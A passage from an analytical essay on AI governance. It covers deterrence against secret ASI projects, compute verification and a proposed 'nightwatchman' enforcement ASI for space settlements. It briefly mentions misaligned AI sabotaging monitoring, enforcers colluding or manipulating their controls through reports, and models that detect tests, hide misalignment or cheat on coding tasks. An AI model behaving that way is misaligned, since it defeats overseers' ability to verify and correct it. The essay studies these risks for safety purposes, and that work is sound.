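| Hardware-enabled guarantees | Design | Whoever approves updates |
| The fingerprint system that Cankaya proposes | Working draft | Each side controls its own checking computers |

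In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) lists 20 hardware mechanisms for monitoring, verification or enforcement, and observes that engineers have barely examined many of the mechanisms that policy proposals rely on. Detection is also only part of enforcement, since inspectors could show everyone that a country had taken too much and still be unable to make it give anything back. Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately leave open who would run the system and what would happen after it found a violation.

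### Why superintelligence might escape deterrence

Critics of the attacker's dilemma accept that it may apply to AGI but doubt that it would apply to ASI. Deterrence assumes that the victims can survive an attack, punish whoever launched it, and monitor everywhere an attacker might prepare. An ASI could undermine all three assumptions by inventing unexpected weapons and building up its strength in places nobody monitors.

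Every term in the deterrence condition then changes in the cheater's favour. An ASI needs few human helpers, so fewer people might expose the project, and *e* falls. *G* rises because the winner could take everything, and *L* falls because the others might be unable to retaliate. A controller who cares little about human losses would have even less to fear.

A secret industrial base could grow too fast for inspectors to find it in time. Suppose it starts with 0.1% of everyone else's capacity and doubles every year while everyone else's stays constant. It would catch up in about ten years, and inspectors with a 20% chance of finding it each year would have an 89% chance of finding it before then. If it doubled every month instead, it would catch up in about ten months, and their chance would fall to 17%. That is too low to deter even a contest between two equal parties, where deterrence requires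 a chance above 50%.

Scher and Thiergart reach a similar conclusion about verification. They warn that superintelligent systems might find new ways to make advanced chips, bypassing inspectors at existing factories, and that even trusted cryptography might fail. They expect verification to need new mechanisms by then, but think that trying to design them now is probably futile. An active shield could face the same problem if one part went rogue with an ASI and the other parts could no longer muster enough force to stop it.

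The objection is most convincing when only the cheater has an ASI. If the inspectors had one too, they might notice patterns that no human would see and design defences just as quickly. But Scher and Thiergart point out that a misaligned system might sabotage the monitoring it was supposed to protect.

### Limits, wider access and better defences

The parties could agree not to build ASI, or at least to wait until they know how to monitor it. Capable AGIs might help them write and enforce such an agreement. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would limit the computation used to train an AI system. The limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, which shows little agreement about where the danger begins. The strictest proposal would also require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100 chips, and satellites can't find groups nearly that small. As algorithms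 improve, the other limits would have to fall too, and inspectors would have to watch ever smaller sites.

A limit would also delay much of the wealth that people hope to share. It would make a successful violation more valuable, because the violator may have the only ASI if everyone else obeys. The parties could reduce this danger by keeping enough chips and expertise in reserve to catch up quickly, but the reserve would need monitoring too.

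A second answer is to give many parties equally strong AI. In the example of the secret industrial base, the hidden base catches up because no one else is growing. If the others grew at the same rate, it would stay at 0.1% of their capacity. Each party would also need chips, energy and factories, since a country that couldn't run its AI could hardly defend itself.

Equal access does not have to be simultaneous, but a long delay could leave a defender unprotected. Suppose a new weapon takes six months to develop after a breakthrough in AI, and a defence against it takes three. A defender who gets the same AI two months after the attacker would have the defence ready a month before the weapon, but one who gets it four months after would have it ready a month too late. Wide access also increases the number of people who could order an attack, which is Herd's objection to a world with many AGIs.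 Giving equal access to a few dozen governments or alliances would therefore be safer than giving an ASI to every person, but citizens would then depend on those governments to protect their shares.

Investment in defence is the third answer, and it doesn't require anyone to detect an attacker's preparations. The aim would be to make the world *defence-dominant*, meaning that protecting resources costs less than taking them. Countries could use software mathematically proven to be secure, stockpile protective equipment against engineered diseases, and spread essential factories over many locations. Small improvements can be enough. If two parties hold equal shares and a fight would destroy a fifth of all resources, lowering the attacker's chance of winning from 70% to 60% turns a profitable attack into an unprofitable one.

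People cannot prepare specifically for a weapon no one has thought of, so defence against an ASI would have to rely on general measures such as spare capacity and rapid repair. Even perfect defences would protect only what people already hold. If a country were impossible to invade, a rival could still claim most of the asteroids and end up with a larger share.

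## A narrow enforcement AI in every settlement

A coalition can deter theft only if its members can respond in time, and they can't do that between stars because neither news nor weapons can travel faster than light. If somebody seizes a settlement 1,000 light years away, the news takes 1,000 years to arrive, and a force travelling at 90% of the speed of light needs about 1,100 more to get there. For a settlement in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, the total is about 5.3 million years.

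Such distant punishment deters hardly anyone. Suppose a thief values each year 0.1% less than the year before, which is very patient by human standards. A loss 2,100 years from now then counts for about 12% of its size. A penalty four times as large as the gain would count for less than half as much as the gain, so theft would still be worthwhile even if everyone were certain to find out about it.

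Forethought adds that nobody would want to punish the thief, because an expedition would be difficult and take a lot of resources, and whoever controls each neighbouring galaxy would prefer to strengthen their own defences. Kevin Kohler, whom Forethought cites, points out that past empires held together with communication delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took to travel from England to Australia.

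Forethought's proposal, published in August 2026, therefore puts an enforcer inside every settlement to stop violations before they happen. The proposal calls it a nightwatchman, after the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only enforces contracts, protects property and defends against attack.

### Why strong defences are not enough

Settlements might not need an enforcer if nobody could profitably conquer them. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson imagines colonists spreading through space a million years from now. Useful resources lie at scattered "oases", such as stars, with almost nothing in between. A colonist sends a "seed" to an oasis, where it builds up an economy until it can launch seeds of its own. Technology has stopped improving, and nearly everyone has the same technology.

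In this model, crossing the gap takes so many resources that an attacker would use more than it gained by conquering even a moderately developed oasis. Long-distance weapons might take few resources to use, but they would destroy the oasis's resources instead of capturing them. Hanson assumes this defensive advantage rather than deriving it, and he claims only that there is at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5% of our descendants.

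The defender also has the advantage in a more detailed analysis of the physics by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, which Wiblin describes in *War in space*. Millidge considers a war between neighbouring galaxies. Lasers would arrive without warning, but the attacker would be aiming with information 2.5 million years old and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive, so it would miss anything that moved unpredictably. Projectiles close to the speed of light could steer towards a target, but a defender who saw the launch would have roughly 250,000 years to prepare, and would only have to push them slightly off course.

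Invasion ships would also have to slow down. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes a passage from Millidge's essay in which a large fleet's braking burns probably last thousands of years, in full view of the defenders. A probe that has just landed has none of these advantages, which belong to a mature civilisation that has spread out and prepared for attack.

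Wiblin concludes that whoever takes a galaxy first will probably keep it, so a land grab lasting a few million years could settle ownership almost permanently.

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, shows how unequal that land grab could be. He assumes that nobody can take resources once someone has claimed them, partly because the owners could burn them rather than surrender them. Two groups then race for everything still unclaimed. If engineers can turn matter entirely into energy, a group that makes a fraction *f* of its resources into probes and uses the rest as fuel can reach a speed of

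*v* = *c*√(1 − *f*²)

where *c* is the speed of light. Suppose one group has twice the resources of the other, and both build the same number of identical probes. If the poorer group puts half of its resources into probes, the richer one needs only a quarter of its own. Their probes travel at 87% and 97% of the speed of light, and the richer group reaches Andromeda about 300,000 years earlier. It can win the race to every other destination too, so a two-to-one advantage becomes a monopoly without anyone firing a shot.

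The poorer group could send fewer, faster probes to a few good targets, but a rival that knew about the plan could copy it and still win. The poorer group's best chance may be to launch early and in secret. The richer group also loses its advantage if both sides can reach the highest speed a probe can survive.

Forethought also argues that racing would be harmful even if settlements were impossible to conquer. A race would waste resources, as in Hanson's 1998 model, and would favour whoever cared most about spreading. Forethought admits that the amount of waste is unclear. Sandberg notes that Hanson's argument for heavy waste relies on many generations of short hops, whereas probes that jump straight to distant galaxies would go through only a few, so competition might lead to different strategies.

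Strong defences would also shield settlements that did terrible things. One could create suffering on an astronomical scale, and nobody outside could stop it. Another might trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would destroy everything in a bubble expanding at the speed of light. Forethought cites an estimate of about 25% for the probability that an advanced civilisation could trigger vacuum decay deliberately.

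### How the nightwatchman would work

Every probe able to found a settlement would carry an ASI with a fixed code that requires respect for property and forbids destroying the universe or creating astronomical suffering. Slow probes, and those without self-replicating equipment, could leave without an ASI. The rule would have to start with the first dangerous probe, because settlers with a head start might outrun or overpower an enforcement ASI sent later.

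After arriving, the nightwatchman would have to keep a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else in the settlement. It would monitor industrial growth and the creation of other ASIs, which would have to be either aligned with it or unable to interfere with it. It would not need to be stronger than neighbouring settlements.

The nightwatchman would not let any probe leave without a copy of the nightwatchman, and it would also stop probes that broke rules against wasteful racing. If this worked every time, a single decision in the Solar System would extend the code to every later settlement. But if a probe ever left without a copy, the settlements descended from it would have no nightwatchman either.

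Forethought therefore wants 100% reliability, meaning that the expected number of failures across all settlements and the whole future should be far below one. It describes billions of galaxies with millions of star systems each. If a billion galaxies had a million settlements each, there would be 10¹⁵ settlements, and the chance of any given one ever failing would have to be far below one in 10¹⁵.

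People could also ask the nightwatchmen to enforce their contracts. Forethought imagines someone on Earth and someone in Andromeda who each agree to run the kind of digital minds that the other values. If the one in Andromeda cheated, the one on Earth might keep honoring the agreement for over two million years before finding out. Nightwatchmen in both places would let each trust the other to keep the agreement. The nightwatchmen might also collect taxes for public goods, such as scientific research.

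Only legitimate authorities could update the code. A vote might add a new prohibition, for example, or scientists might discover a new way to destroy the universe that every nightwatchman should look out for. Forethought does not settle who would vote or how. It expects scientific updates to be rare because people will probably understand most such dangers before they leave the Solar System.

An update would take around 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so two settlements that traded with each other could follow different rules for thousands of years. As the universe expands, the most distant settlements would eventually stop receiving updates. Someone could also use the update process to seize power, as with AI chips that accept new rules remotely. Anyone who could issue an update that the nightwatchmen accepted as genuine would control the strongest force in every settlement it reached.

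### What equal shares would add

The proposal protects existing claims, however unequal they are. If one person owned 99% of the galaxies when the probes left, the nightwatchmen would defend that person's 99%. To guarantee equal shares, the code would have to include an equal division before the first launch.

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, an earlier proposal for a peacekeeping AI on Earth, gives a reason not to rush that division. It describes a hypothetical treaty in 1700 in which England offers the other major powers all of Canada in exchange for the rest of the Milky Way. Nobody today would consider the treaty legitimate, because those powers did not speak for future people or understand what they were giving up. The AI would therefore block premature claims to space as well as invasions.

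A commenter on that proposal pointed out that banning war also changes what each party gets if negotiations fail. On Earth, everyone could fall back on the property they already have, but unclaimed space has no such default. The major powers might reject any default that left them worse off than they expected to be without the AI. The default could be an equal share for each person, but strong countries have less reason to accept this, for the reasons given in the argument about creating an enforcer in advance.

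Unequal power could also return when the AI interprets the rules. Under the same proposal, the AI might resolve ambiguities by working out a fair bargain between the world powers "in proportion to how much power they have". An equal-share code would need a different rule for unclear cases, because this one would favor the strongest parties wherever the code was ambiguous.

The code would also have to control what people did with their shares. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* proposes banning indirect transfers as well as sales, so that people couldn't use their shares as collateral or lease them out for a thousand years. It cites post-Soviet Russia, where ordinary citizens received shares in state companies but mostly sold them cheaply, and a few people took control of the companies within a decade.

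A reader of the announcement *AI 2040 Plan A* doubts that this would happen with space. If everyone held about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. This is a reasonable objection for immediate cash sales, but a buyer could promise to pay later from the resources. The nightwatchmen would make such promises credible by enforcing contracts across space, so the code would have to exclude contracts that transfer shares.

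The nightwatchmen would also have to keep a list of claimants and decide whether somebody's copies counted as new people. Telescopes would be little help because, as Forethought notes, computers running one kind of mind probably look much like computers running another, so someone would have to inspect what was running on them.

Finally, each person would need protection from local rulers. Forethought wants inhabitants to govern themselves however they wish, as long as they obey the few galactic prohibitions. A ruler might then legally tax away almost all of the citizens' resources, and the nightwatchman would do nothing as long as no other settlement suffered. To prevent this, the nightwatchman would have to review local laws, taxes and punishments, a much broader job than keeping probes out of other people's star systems.

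### Local dominance under a shared code

The nightwatchmen would have no central ruler, and none of them could defeat all the others. But each would be a dominant enforcer within its own settlement, because the inhabitants could not overpower it and their neighbours could not arrive in time to help.

If every nightwatchman reliably followed the same code and accepted the same updates, the whole system would probably also be a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense, similar to his example of a self-enforcing moral code. Nightwatchmen thousands of light years apart could not restrain one another, so the system would not be distributed enforcement.

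Dividing the force among settlements limits the damage that one bad enforcer can do, but it does not solve the problem of keeping each enforcer in check. If a settlement's nightwatchman started robbing people, an honest one at the next star would not help them. The division doesn't even limit the damage if all the nightwatchmen fail in the same way or obey the same false update.

### Lock-in and surveillance

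Forethought concedes that launching the nightwatchmen would be a lock-in event. If their code forbade too much or was too hard to change, it could stop moral and social progress. If it forbade too little, it would leave loopholes, and if it was too easy to change, people would be able to rewrite it for their own benefit. Forethought recommends careful reflection before settling the final version, and argues that its plan may be close to the minimum lock-in needed to avoid catastrophe.

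Probes that left later could make up the delay by flying slightly faster. In Sandberg's model, a probe travelling a billion light years makes up for a one-year delay by increasing its speed by a billionth of the speed of light. People could use the time to improve the code as well as the engines. But a group that expected to lose an open race would still be tempted to leave early, so somebody would have to stop unauthorised launches in the meantime. A coalition could still respond quickly, because this would happen in the Solar System, where light takes about four hours to travel from the Sun to Neptune.

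Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once settlers had reached every available star system and the expansion of the universe had separated the galaxies for good. A disaster in one galaxy could then no longer reach another. But this would be a poor time to stop enforcing equal shares, because people within a galaxy could still rob one another.

Surveillance would have to be extensive even under the narrow code. The nightwatchman would look for superweapons, unauthorised spacecraft and attempts to disable it. Forethought thinks it might need to monitor every large industrial facility, but hopes that watching each individual will be unnecessary. Forethought would also allow looser checks on evading galactic taxes, which would be tolerable if only a few people did it, than on triggering vacuum decay, where even one case would be unacceptable.

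Enforcing equal shares falls between these extremes. The checks could miss some small thefts without ending the guarantee. But someone could commit fraud, coerce others or run uncounted copies in a private home or on a small computer, and checks limited to factories would miss this.

### One design or many

If all the nightwatchmen shared a design, they would also share its flaws. If that design had a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, there would be a 1% chance of losing every settlement.

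If engineers instead create a hundred independent designs and use each in 1% of settlements, the chance that at least one is flawed rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But if the damage stays local, each flawed design affects only 1% of settlements. The expected loss is still 1%, while the chance of losing more than 5% of settlements falls from 1 in 100 to roughly 1 in 2,000.

That benefit disappears if the harm always spreads. One design's failure to prevent vacuum decay could destroy everyone within reach, so the hundred designs would carry a 63% risk of total loss instead of 1%. *What to do in a vulnerable universe* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who notes that a civilisation with 100 billion settled systems would face 100 billion centuries' worth of such risk every century.

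Whether variety helps depends on the chance that a flawed design causes harm that spreads everywhere.

| Number of independent designs | Chance of losing everything if harm never spreads | If it spreads 1% of the time | If it spreads 10% of the time | If it always spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | Almost 0 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.6% |
| 100 | Almost 0 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

With *n* designs, variety lowers the risk of total loss only if the chance that a failure spreads is below about 1/*n*. The best choice may therefore differ between parts of the code. If a nightwatchman allowed theft within its settlement, the damage would probably stay there, which favours many designs. If it let out an unwatched probe early in the expansion, the probe's descendants could take a vast territory, but once others had settled and fortified most stars, little would be left to take.

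Another option is to put several designs in the same settlement. The earlier proposal for Earth suggests that an American and a Chinese nightwatchman could oversee each other, or that one system could decide what to do, another could check that the decision was within the rules, and a third could carry it out. Suppose every settlement had three nightwatchmen of equal strength and different design, and any two could overrule or disable the third. If each design had an independent 1% chance of a flaw, the chance that at least two were flawed would be about 0.03%. This would lower the risk whether or not the harm spread.

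Having three nightwatchmen in each settlement would also mean that no single AI is dominant. The calculation again assumes that their flaws are independent. Designers who used the same training methods could make the same mistake, and a badly written code would mislead all three. Two nightwatchmen could also collude against the third, and nobody else in the settlement would be strong enough to stop them.

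### Whether anyone can hold an AI to a narrow mandate

Forethought would probably oppose its own plan without a strong guarantee that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. Forethought does not think anyone should trust today's governments with such power, because technology for catching terrorists can also find political dissidents. But it expects people will eventually be able to build provably secure AI systems with precisely specified tasks.

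A commenter on the earlier proposal questioned how much an ASI would add. Existing technology probably already allows very strong commitments, such as a threat by all the other nuclear powers to attack whoever breaks an agreement. The commenter thought governments do not make such commitments because they do not know what they want to commit to. The commenter also thought that an enforcer that would use its surveillance only for enforcement might be a big advantage, but somebody would have to prove that it has this property.

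Current AI systems are far from meeting this condition. Kolt and colleagues reported that some recognise safety tests or conceal their misalignment. Models also cheat on programming tasks. An enforcer that nobody can stop would need to follow instructions more reliably than an assistant, which can be useful even if it follows them only most of the time.

Testing alone could not show that the nightwatchmen were reliable enough. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a violation, testers can be 95% confident only that its violation rate is below about 3/*n*. A million clean tests would therefore be compatible with three violations per million decisions. If 10¹⁵ nightwatchmen each made one important decision, that rate would produce three billion violations. A system that can distinguish tests from real use might also pass every test and misbehave later.

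Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, could in principle give a stronger guarantee. Forethought hopes to combine it with backups and error correction. But a proof needs an exact specification. A rule that no probe may leave without an approved copy of the nightwatchman is fairly close to exact, since engineers could build the check into every launcher. A ban on torture is much harder to specify. The *AI 2040* supplement says an advanced ASI might need substantial thinking to work out the ban's precise limits.

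The nightwatchman also has to be smart enough to outwit any other ASI in its settlement, and a system that smart may be too complex for anyone to prove safe. Forethought quotes a suggestion by Avi Parrack to combine highly intelligent, provably safe systems with simple enforcement mechanisms. For example, a simple mechanism might control the weapons and launchers while an ASI looks for threats and recommends responses. This would limit what a faulty ASI could do, unless the ASI could manipulate the mechanism through its reports.

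Enforcing equal shares involves some tasks that are comparatively easy to specify, such as counting star systems and stopping probes from entering someone else's. Other tasks, such as deciding whether a lease is a disguised sale or whether a copy has become a separate person, require judgement that nobody knows how to verify. An enforcement AI limited to the easier tasks could protect an equal division of star systems from invasion, but it would not protect owners from their own governments or from contracts that took their shares away.
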